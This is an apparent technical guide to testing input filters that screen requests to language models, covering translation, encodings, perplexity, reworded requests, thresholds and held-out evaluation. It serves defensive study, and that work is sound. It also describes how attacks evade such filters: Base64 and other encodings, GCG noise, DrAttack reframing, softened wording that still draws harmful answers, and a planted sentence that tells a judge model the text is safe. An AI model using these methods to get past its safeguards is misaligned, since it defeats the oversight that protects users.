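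Tan and colleagues tried to fix this by having GPT-4o mini translate their Singlish training texts into Malay and Tamil. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, a classifier trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9%, and adding the translations reduced this to 23.1%. Based on a manual review, the researchers suspect that the translator lost the offensive meaning or misunderstood the context. A plain question about satellites should lose less in translation than a local insult, so translated examples may still work for a scope filter, but a native speaker should check them.

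### Translating the request first

Another option is to translate each request into the filter's language before classifying it. Bell and colleagues compared this with direct classification for toxic text in 17 languages. When no classifier had been trained on matching data, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best classifier run on the original text in 13 of 16 languages. When one had, translation did better in only three of seven.

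The first comparison is slightly biased towards translation, because the researchers could choose the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. When they held the classifier fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the advantage is probably real.

Bell and colleagues found that translation helped more in languages with plenty of text and good translators. Alanova and colleagues reverse this finding, citing the work as showing that translation has the greatest benefit over multilingual classifiers in low-resource languages. For those languages, Bell and colleagues found that translating the text and then using a conventional classifier was better, in six of seven cases, than asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge it.

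A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate harmful text. Llama 3.1 8B refused often enough that researchers studied its refusals separately, and further training on translation reduced them in every language. An attack filter that uses such a translator needs a way to handle refusals. Passing an empty translation to the classifier would be the worst choice, because empty text doesn't resemble any attack.

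*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack filter that translates every request into English before running three checks on it. The paper reports catch rates from 94.3% to 99.5% across English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with false refusals of 2.1% or less. These results support the design only weakly. The English catch rate varies from 96.5% to 99.5% depending on the main model behind the filter, although a check on the request alone shouldn't depend on that model. All of these rates are also below the 99.97% that the paper reports for its main test. The claim that the filter covers more than 100 languages rests on tests in five.

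Neither study tested translating inputs before they reach a scope filter. Translation might work better for this kind of filter, because the subject of a question is easier to preserve than the force of an insult. A Japanese export-control filter could also compare an English question, translated into Japanese, with its existing Japanese examples, so one threshold might work for both languages.

### Allowing only one language

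A service that operates in one language can use a simple language detector to reject input in any other. This blocks cross-lingual attacks without needing an embedding model that works across languages, and the company can state in the refusal which language to use. The Japanese BERT filter may already do something similar by accident, but an explicit rule is easier to test and explain.

The rule has to allow some foreign words. A Japanese exporter may paste in an English product name or a line from a foreign customer's order, and a detector that rejects any foreign word would refuse both. A detector that checks only the main language of the message would admit a long Japanese introduction followed by an off-topic request in English, so the embedding filter still has to check mixed messages. For a public service in Singapore, where people routinely mix languages within a sentence, a one-language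 rule would turn away the service's intended users.

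## What happens when the wording hides the intent?

The user's intent is still explicit in a translated request. Other disguises hide the intent without changing the language, and different disguises need different countermeasures.

Some users swap letters for look-alikes or put the whole request into a code that the main model can read. The filter then can't recognise the words, but normalising or decoding the text can restore them. Others add a string that a program has tuned to stop the main model from refusing. The harmful words usually stay in place, and the string is itself a sign of an attack because it looks nothing like ordinary writing. The hardest disguise to detect is fluent text that presents the request as part of a story or research project, or avoids naming the harm. It removes the telltale words without adding anything odd, so the filter has to infer what the user is trying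 to achieve.

### Altered characters and encodings

Normalising means converting text to a standard form before scoring it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes how to do this for a detector of AI-written text. The program replaces look-alike letters from Cyrillic, Greek and other character sets, and standardises quotation marks, dashes and fractions. It then removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The look-alikes need a separate replacement table because Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, defines the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as unrelated letters.

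These steps suit English better than some other languages. In Japanese, for example, a small mark distinguishes *ga* from *ka*, and Unicode can separate it from the letter as if it were an accent. Removing it would turn the word for "gas" (ガス) into the word for "dregs" (カス), so a Japanese filter should keep such marks.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising incoming text was an effective defence, but that normalising the training data removed altered examples the detector could have learned from. A codebook filter is probably an exception, because its stored attacks should go through the same normalisation steps as the requests. Otherwise, an attack stored with odd characters may not match the same attack in a normalised request.

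A filter also needs a decoder to catch encoded instructions. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, an input scanner handled look-alike letters, invisible characters and full-width letters without help. It missed instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and in the encoding used for web addresses. Attackers can also put one encoding inside another. The paper proposes decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing, and scanning the result each time.

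In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) measured how much decoding can help. Their attack filter, built to run in tens of milliseconds, embeds each request with a 33-million-parameter model and passes the embedding to a small classifier. It refuses the request if the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.25 or more. The filter caught only 7 of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, but caught all 100 after they added a step that finds the encoded text, decodes it and labels it as decoded.

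That gain is far too large to be chance, but it shows only that the decoder can undo the encoding it was written for. Ahmed and colleagues name two other encodings that attackers use, and their filter has no step for decoding either. They also didn't test harmless encoded text, so the "decoded" label may be raising the score. Their printed rule for finding Base64 is also too broad, because it matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet. That alphabet includes every English letter, so the rule matches the word "help". A practical rule would require a longer run of characters and check that the decoded result is readable.

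A filter can also detect encoded text without identifying the encoding. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but break encoded text into fragments. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cut 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-shifting cipher, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for separating ordinary from encoded text with that tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token.

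This method was at least 99.1% accurate for every disguise and all four tokenizers on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also scan a message with a sliding window to find a coded passage in ordinary text. Chinese and Arabic need special treatment because their ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts, but they did not test disguised text in those scripts. Part numbers and chemical formulas may also break into short tokens, so an export-control service would have to check whether the sliding-window version flags them.

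For most customer-service bots, recognising encoded text is enough. Few customers have a reason to send encoded text, so the bot can ask for plain text, and its developers don't have to maintain a decoder for every known encoding. A coding assistant can't do this, because programmers often paste encoded strings.

Without any of these steps, filters probably treat encoded text much like an unfamiliar language, with a scope filter tending to refuse it and an attack filter tending to admit it.

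### Noise and perplexity

The usual measure of statistical oddity is perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the $n$ tokens of a text have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Machine-made noise scores much higher. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of strings from GCG, a well-known attack program, had a perplexity above 1,000.

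Because perplexity is an average, adding ordinary text to a noisy message lowers its score. Suppose a request has 40 ordinary tokens with probability 1/20 each, followed by 20 noise tokens with probability 1/5,000 each. The perplexity of the noise is 5,000, but that of the whole message is only about 126. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would miss it unless it scored short stretches separately.

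An embedding filter may catch harmful prompts with added noise without extra help. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 harmful prompts with GCG-style noise, and their filter caught all of them, with an average score of 0.79. But the harmful requests were still in plain words, and the noise was the kind meant to confuse a main model, not the filter. An attacker could instead tune the added text against the filter's own embedding model, as Liang and colleagues did against semantic caches.

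Perplexity is of little use for detecting attacks disguised in fluent text. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of harmless prompts and prompt injections, and found the two distributions "nearly inseparable". *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) calls perplexity "reverse detection" for hand-written jailbreaks, because harmless prompts often score higher. One likely reason is length. The first few words of any text are hard to predict, and they make up a larger share of a short question than of a long, well-written story.

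### Innocent frames and a lower threshold

The same Reflex-Guard filter did badly on fluent disguises. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a published method that breaks up a harmful request and rebuilds it inside an innocent-looking structure. At the default threshold, the filter caught none of them. At 0.03, it caught them all, reportedly without refusing any of 2,000 harmless prompts. These are the catch rates at several thresholds, in per cent:

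| Threshold | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompts caught | 100 | 75 | 58 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompts in general caught | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 95.9 |

The paper also says that most of the disguised prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would have missed nearly all of them. But the table implies scores between 0.03 and 0.07, with an average between 0.047 and 0.057. The paper's stated average of 0.05 fits the table, so the range of 0.019 to 0.023 is probably wrong and the catch rates may well be right.

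A more serious problem is that the claim of no false refusals contradicts another result in the paper. The claim rests on a statement that the highest score among the 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027. If so, the filter should also have refused none of them at a threshold of 0.25. But the paper reports that only 95.2% of the refusals at 0.25 were correct. With 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless test prompts, that means about 124 harmless prompts scored 0.25 or more. A threshold of 0.03 would refuse at least as many, so the false refusal rate would be at least 6%.

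### Harm or source?

The training data is another reason to doubt these results. All 13,000 harmful training prompts came from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. All 13,000 harmless ones reportedly came from AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. A classifier could separate the two groups by learning differences in their writers' phrasing, without learning anything about harm.

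This often happens with mixed collections of prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets, using a language model's activations as input. A classifier of the same general kind could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The attack classifier's AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from familiar datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. For the test on left-out datasets, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Eleven of these were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could easily learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. Both datasets in Reflex-Guard's training data were also entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

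Ahmed and colleagues took their harmful test prompts from other sources, which is a safeguard, but their harmless test prompts came from the same source as the harmless training prompts. A classifier could therefore also do well by recognising that source and treating most other writing as harmful.

The test set includes 800 harmful prompts in Bengali, a language absent from the harmful training data, and the embedding model is built for English. Yet the filter missed only about 105 of all 2,568 harmful prompts, so it must have caught at least about 695 of the Bengali ones. It probably caught them because they looked unfamiliar, in which case it would also refuse an innocent question in Bengali. But it doesn't treat all unfamiliar text as harmful, since it let through 93% of the undecoded Base64.

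The reported dataset sizes also conflict with those in other papers. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes AlpacaEval as a fixed set of 805 instructions, but Reflex-Guard has 15,000 harmless prompts. If the researchers drew the same 805 repeatedly, nearly every harmless test prompt was also in the training data. They may instead have used a larger collection with a similar name. They also report choosing from 160,583 harmful red-team prompts, whereas *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 38,961 attacks in that dataset and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which introduced it, reports about 40,000. The larger number might come from counting each message in a conversation separately.

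The decoding result still holds despite all this, because it compares the same classifier on the same 100 prompts with and without decoding. The overall catch rate of 95.9% is much less trustworthy.

### Can each kind of attack have its own threshold?

Ahmed and colleagues propose using a threshold of 0.03 when a request contains signs of a structured disguise, such as a research or teaching pretext, and 0.25 otherwise. Using two thresholds makes sense only if the filter would refuse too many ordinary requests at 0.03. If it really refused none, the company could use that threshold for every request and would also catch more of the other attacks.

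The proposal depends on recognising the disguise before scoring the request. An attacker who leaves out the expected phrases gets the looser threshold, so a disguised request that scores 0.05 passes. Students and researchers who describe their work honestly get the stricter threshold.

Even if the kind of attack were known, a new threshold would help only if the filter scored those attacks higher than harmless text. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this by setting each detector's threshold to refuse 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then applying that threshold to other kinds of attack. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of harmless-sounding instructions hidden in documents. Its AUC on the hidden instructions was 0.63, not much better than guessing, so no threshold would have worked well. A 7-billion-parameter language model classifying the same kind of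 text missed 80.5% but had an AUC of 0.91. Most of its misses came from a badly placed threshold, and a better one would have caught many of the attacks.

Biswas also stresses that the detectors missed attacks "with near-certainty", giving them scores close to zero. These low scores add less than they seem to, because the three small detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed had to score below 0.028.

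A safer use for warning signs is to decide which requests get a closer look. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest sending requests that score near the threshold to a person or a slower language model. But their disguised prompts scored well below 0.25, so the review would have to include scores as low as 0.03. The amount of extra review would depend on how many ordinary requests score between 0.03 and 0.25, which Ahmed and colleagues would have to measure on real traffic.

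The slower judge adds a risk, because instructions in the text it checks can influence its verdict. When Biswas added a sentence to about 210 attacks telling the judge that the text was safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The small detectors caught far more of the attacks with that sentence added, presumably because it looked like a typical prompt injection.

### Saying the same thing less bluntly

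An attacker doesn't need an elaborate frame to hide intent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human reviewers checked that all three versions of each request had the same aim. Each guard model had a threshold that refused 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests each guard model flagged and, in the last row, the percentage the main model answered at least once in eight tries.

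| Model | Blunt | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 94 | 77 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99 | 89 | 40 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 88 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 76 | 74 | 59 |
| Main model (Gemma-4-31B), answered | 2 | 11 | 53 |

When requests were worded more softly, the guard models caught fewer of them and the main model was more willing to answer. The main model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each. Of these, the best guard model let through 153 and the worst 321. Most of the softer requests still got harmful answers. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

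Even when Karne allowed the guard models to refuse 10% of harmless prompts, they let through more than a third of those 344 requests on average. Combining two guard models barely helped at the same false refusal rate, because they tended to miss the same requests.

These guard models are much larger than the usual pre-filter, and small classifiers have trouble with rewording too. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared word-count and embedding classifiers with classifiers that read the activations of 15 language models. The test included reworded requests, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. Classifiers that read the activations at the end of the user's request did about as well as embedding classifiers trained on the same examples, and caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused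 on their own. For every model, a word-count classifier ranked prompts by harm better than Latent Guard, an earlier activation-based method. A company therefore gains little against rewording by replacing an embedding classifier with one that reads the model's activations.

Training on reworded examples is more promising. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests, and its catch rate on requests the main model would answer rose from 24% to 98%. Training on the same data without the rewordings raised it only to 42%. The full set made the guard model refuse harmless text more often, especially text phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests at several levels of bluntness reduced that problem, and the catch rate was still 89%. A common alternative, adding harmless prompts that look dangerous, made the guard model treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety and undid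 its gains on unfamiliar tests.

The same approach might work for a small embedding classifier, but Karne trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model. If an embedding places an indirect harmful question almost on top of an innocent one, a small classifier can't separate them, however many examples it is trained on.

Some requests are ambiguous to any reader. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that another guard model's misses included a phrase about how to "take out more cars", which the dataset labels harmful, and "wipe out the competition", which is ordinary business talk with a doubtful label. The paper notes that some snippets cannot be classified without the rest of the conversation.

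A scope filter on a narrow assistant can refuse some of these disguises without judging intent. For example, a long role-play story has little in common with a question about export rules, whatever the story conceals. But the filter can't do much about a polite, on-topic question about how goods could avoid an export licence, and an honest exporter might ask something very similar.

### An audit that predicted how defences would fail

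Pratap and colleagues tested six published defences against fluent jailbreaks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and did not adapt them to any defence. A defence that fails this test therefore fails even against attackers who copy public prompts without tailoring them to it.

Before looking at the results, the researchers drew up an "assumption ledger". For each defence, they recorded the assumption it relies on about attacks, whether a fluent jailbreak could satisfy that assumption, and the pattern they expected in the data if it could not. For example, Erase-and-Check deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. This method relies on the attack having added a separable string at the end. If the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, deleting more should make no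 difference. Attack success was 13.16% whether the researchers deleted 10%, 30% or 50%.

With no defence, an average of 13.3% of attacks succeeded across the six models. With the five defences for single messages, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. (The sixth defence monitors conversations in which the attacker spreads a request over several messages.) The choice of main model mattered much more. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

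The perplexity filter gave the clearest result. The ledger predicted almost no detections, and the filter made none in 3,000 records. Yet attack success under this filter was 11.5% rather than 13.3%, and Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%. A companion rule based on token counts filtered 803 of the records, which may explain some of that drop. But it can't explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%, because blocking prompts doesn't make a model answer more of them.

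Erase-and-Check shows the same problem on a larger scale. As the paper describes it, this defense can also only block prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11%. A change that large is very unlikely to be chance. Either something else differed between the runs, or the researchers sent the shortened prompts to the model.

The study's most striking claim is that a defence can make a model less safe. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and takes a majority vote on the results. With it, the attack success rate against Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03. But the same test gives about 0.016 for Phi-4's 13-point fall under the perplexity filter, even though that filter detected nothing. The 14-point rise is therefore weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm.

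The change with Self-Denoised Smoothing is harder to dismiss, since it cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%. This method hides 30% of a prompt's tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such versions. The predictions in the ledger were that the model would simply rebuild the attack and that the votes would be noisy, so almost any result would have fitted. The perplexity prediction was much better because a single page of detections would have refuted it.

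### A ledger for choosing a filter

A company can use the same method before it builds anything. It lists what each candidate filter presumes, asks whether its likely attackers can break that presumption cheaply, and writes down the result it would expect if they did. Here is such a ledger for disguised wording, with the evidence so far:

| Filter | Presumption | Expected result if it is false | Evidence |
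|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack filter without a decoder | The filter can read the request | It misses encoded copies of attacks it catches in plain text | Reflex-Guard caught 7% of Base64 prompts, and 100% after decoding |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks look odder than ordinary requests | Few detections at any usable threshold | None in 3,000 records |
| Guard model | Harmful requests state their aim openly | The catch rate falls as the same request becomes less blunt | Llama Guard 3 fell from 94% to 15% |
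| Centroid scope filter | Unwanted requests are off-topic | Harmful on-topic questions pass about as often as ordinary ones | No direct test in these studies |

Each prediction should include a number that would prove it wrong. The company should also run the undefended system several times, since the audit's results show how much attack success can change for reasons unrelated to the filter.

Readers can use the ledger to rule out a filter before testing it. For instance, a shop worried about people copying role-play prompts from the internet has no reason to use a perplexity filter, because those prompts are fluent. Empty evidence cells show which tests are missing. For the export-control assistant, the most valuable missing test is in the last row, and it needs only a few dozen questions about evading the rules, written by someone who knows the field.

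## How should a filter be tested before it is relied on?

An assumption ledger tells a company which tests to run, but the result of any test depends on the filter's threshold. The company therefore has to set the threshold on legitimate requests before it counts a single attack:

1. Decide what share of legitimate requests the service can afford to refuse.
2. Collect real legitimate requests that played no part in building the filter, and split them into two groups.
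3. Use one group to set the threshold that gives the chosen false refusal rate, and the other to check that rate.
4. Without moving the threshold, measure the catch rate for each kind of attack separately.

Setting the threshold is easy. If the company has 1,000 legitimate requests and will accept blocking 1% of them, it sorts their scores and sets an attack filter's threshold just below the tenth highest. It sets a scope filter's threshold just above the tenth lowest.

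Many researchers instead choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy or F1 score, as Rzepka and colleagues did, but this doesn't control the false refusal rate. A threshold also can't be copied from one version of a filter to the next. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same small encoder five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

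### Whose legitimate requests?

Curated prompts are a poor substitute for real traffic when testing a filter. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter and four detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to refuse 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tried the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, refused between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not rates this high.

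Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts fixed the false refusals, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. These are its results with Llama-2, averaged over twelve kinds of published jailbreak:

| Threshold set on | Intended false refusals | Actual false refusals on ToxicChat | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

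All three rows describe the same detector and the same attacks. At the 1% target, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% with any of the four language models. These detectors aren't embedding filters, but any filter with a threshold can fail this way.

A service that hasn't launched has no traffic of its own, so it can run the filter during a pilot and record scores without refusing any requests. Someone then has to read the requests the filter would have refused, because real logs contain attacks, and counting those as mistakes would overstate the filter's false positive rate.

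### Why a high AUC can hide a poor filter

A filter with a high AUC can still catch no attacks at the threshold the company has to use. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92 of 100 legitimate requests and lower than the other eight, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If the company can refuse at most five of the 100, the threshold has to fall among those top eight, above every attack, and the filter catches nothing. If the company could accept eight refusals, the filter would catch every attack.

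MTK showed a very similar pattern on SAA, a family of jailbreaks that end in a machine-tuned string. With Llama-2, its AUC on these attacks was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of them when it refused 5.4% of legitimate prompts, and all of them when it refused 7.6%. With Llama-3, its AUC was 0.918, and it caught 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% target.

AUC is still useful for finding out why a catch rate is low. If the AUC is high, as it was here, a slightly looser threshold may solve the problem. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of 0.09 on the same attacks with Llama-3, so it usually scored them as safer than legitimate prompts. No reasonable threshold would fix that, and the company would need another filter. A filter that needs little compute would be enough for this family of attacks, since the perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt at the 1% target with three of the four language models.

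An average over all attacks can mislead, much as AUC can. MTK's 57.0% in the table combines 93.6% for one family of automatically generated jailbreaks with 3.4% for requests translated into Zulu. A company whose users might write in Zulu needs to know the Zulu result as well as the average.

### What the rates mean in traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are attacks and 99,000 are legitimate. The table compares having no filter with using either of two filters that each refuse 1% of legitimate requests.

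| | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that catches 85% | 850 | 990 | 46% | 98.9% |
| Filter that catches 5% | 50 | 990 | 5% | 98.1% |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

Having no filter gives the highest accuracy. The two filters have nearly the same accuracy, although one stops 17 times as many attacks as the other.

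The counts are a better basis for a decision. The first filter blocks about 1.2 legitimate users for each attack it stops, and the second blocks about 20. A company that only wants to stop strangers from getting free code from its model would probably reject the second filter and might well hesitate over the first. If a single successful attack could do serious damage, the first would be easy to justify.

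In this traffic, raising the catch rate by one percentage point stops ten more attacks, while lowering the false refusal rate by one point spares 990 users. The difference narrows if attacks are more common. If they made up 5% of requests, the planning assumption in CIO's article, the first filter would stop 4,250 attacks and refuse 950 legitimate requests. Few companies know before launch what share of their requests will be attacks, so they should repeat the calculation for several possible shares.

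### How many test requests are enough?

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. If a filter refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test requests, the 95% interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

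When the filter refuses every request, $\hat p$ is 1 and the lower end of the interval simplifies to $n/(n+3.84)$. Several filters in the export-control study refused all 34 off-topic questions in English, which supports a catch rate of at least 34/37.84, or about 90%. A score of 60 out of 60 would raise the lower end to about 94%, and the Gemma centroid filter's 336 out of 336 raises it to about 99% for questions of that kind.

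The same arithmetic applies to false refusals. If a filter refuses none of 34 legitimate requests, the true rate could still be about 10%, which would be too high for most services. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, a company needs to test 381 legitimate requests with no refusals. Ten refusals in 1,000 requests would be consistent with a true rate of 0.5% to 1.8%.

The formula assumes that the test requests are independent, and many collections break that assumption. The SAA prompts that MTK's developers released all contain the same underlying request with different endings. Tehabsim and colleagues had to build a new set of 850 different requests to find out whether the poor result was specific to that request. MTK also did poorly on the new set, catching 0.7% of it with Llama-3. In one case study in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*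 (2026), voluntary guidelines from the Singapore government, testers turned 68 seed questions into 680 adversarial prompts. Those prompts may have exposed more faults than the 68 questions would have, but a Wilson interval with $n=680$ would be too narrow.

### Testing on unfamiliar data

However large the sample, the interval applies only to requests of the same kind. The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle all the data and set some aside, which leaves near-copies in both the training and test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a small encoder scored 100% on such a test, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the test consisted mostly of three types of attack withheld from training.

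A stricter method is to train the filter on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin did this with classifiers trained on the activations of four language models. Depending on the model, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation. The loss on any one dataset was hard to predict. With Llama-3.1, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The classifier using Llama-3.1's activations caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the one using a small Qwen model's activations caught none of them.

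False refusal rates also varied with the source of the text. At the same threshold, and with neither collection in its training data, Fomin's Llama-3.1 classifier refused 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in a collection from the company Enron. A company that tested it only on Dolly before using it in an email assistant would underestimate how often it refuses harmless emails.

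Classifiers trained on embeddings have the same problem. The best random forest built by Galinkin and Sablotny had an average F1 of 0.97 in cross-validation but only 0.28 on ToxicChat. Part of the drop occurs because only about 2% of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreaks, and F1 falls when attacks are rare. The rest reflects worse detection, since the filter missed most of those jailbreaks.

Guard models also carry this risk, even though they are much larger. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard (8B) judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that developers had trained their models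 on the public prompts.

The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the two sets mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard model that admitted everything would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, so it would seem to generalise badly without having memorised anything, while one that refused too much could seem to generalise well. Young sensibly advises ranking guard models mainly by how well they generalise, but this gap is the wrong way to measure that. The catch rate on the new prompts is clearer evidence. Qwen3Guard judged 49 of the 145 correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%.

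Overlap between the test and training data may have little effect on a filter's overall catch rate if the overlapping part is a small share of the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact guard model whose developers found that one category of a public attack set had leaked into its training data. Removing that category from the test lowered the catch rate from 80.6% to 78.4%. The figures imply that the category made up only about a tenth of the set, so removing it could not have changed the total much.

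A filter can also score badly on new data because the test measures something it wasn't built to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, which was new to the detector. The paper treats this as a complete failure to generalise, but JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, and the detector is designed for prompt injection. It also caught none of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's tests. It was probably working as intended, so the result supports checking what a filter is meant to detect more than it supports warnings about memorisation.

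Detector rankings also change with the test set, so a company can't choose a filter from someone else's ranking. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared word-based, embedding-based and encoder-based detectors on several unfamiliar test sets. Encoders did best overall, but no detector was best on every set, and a simple word-based one stayed competitive on a set with difficult harmless prompts.

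A company with a small collection can still apply the principle by withholding one month of logs, one customer's requests or one writer's examples. One expert wrote all the on-topic questions for the export-control filter, so the test questions should come from other people, preferably the researchers who send the enquiries.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

An attack filter can do well on ordinary traffic and still refuse any prompt that contains a suspicious word. NotInject, which Li and Liu published in 2024, tests for this by measuring how often a filter wrongly refuses 339 harmless prompts. These prompts contain words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore" or "system".

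*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks the results down by the number of trigger words. As the number rose from one to three, the false refusal rate increased from 1.8% to 10.6% for a Granite model, from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard and from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. Each level has only 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's increase is four prompts. ShieldGemma refused none of the prompts, but it also let through about 95% of the attacks in the PromptScreen test.

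Prompts written around a list of trigger words may be too easy. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from public collections, choosing those that discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models, and wrote 600 difficult ones themselves. They then tested three small detectors that had performed very well on ordinary data:

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False refusals, ordinary test | False refusals, public look-alikes | False refusals, written look-alikes |
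|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false refusals on the public look-alikes to 10%. The lowest average false refusal rate any detector reached at that F1 was 22.6%. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored about a third of all the look-alikes at 0.9 or more, so these mistakes were far from the decision boundary.

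Training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false refusals on the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, but not on those from public collections. A company that adds such examples to its training data should therefore test on look-alikes from a different source, just as it would with attacks.

These rates come from prompts chosen to trigger false refusals, so they don't predict the rate in ordinary traffic. If one request in 50 resembled the public look-alikes, the DeBERTa detector's mistakes on them would add about 0.6 percentage points to its overall false refusal rate. They would add far more at a computer security help desk. Subject matter alone can also raise the rate. In another of Shire and Kim's tests, the word-count detector refused none of the harmless medical texts but 25.2% of the harmless legal ones. This is a concern for an export-control assistant, where legal language and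 words like "missile" are normal.

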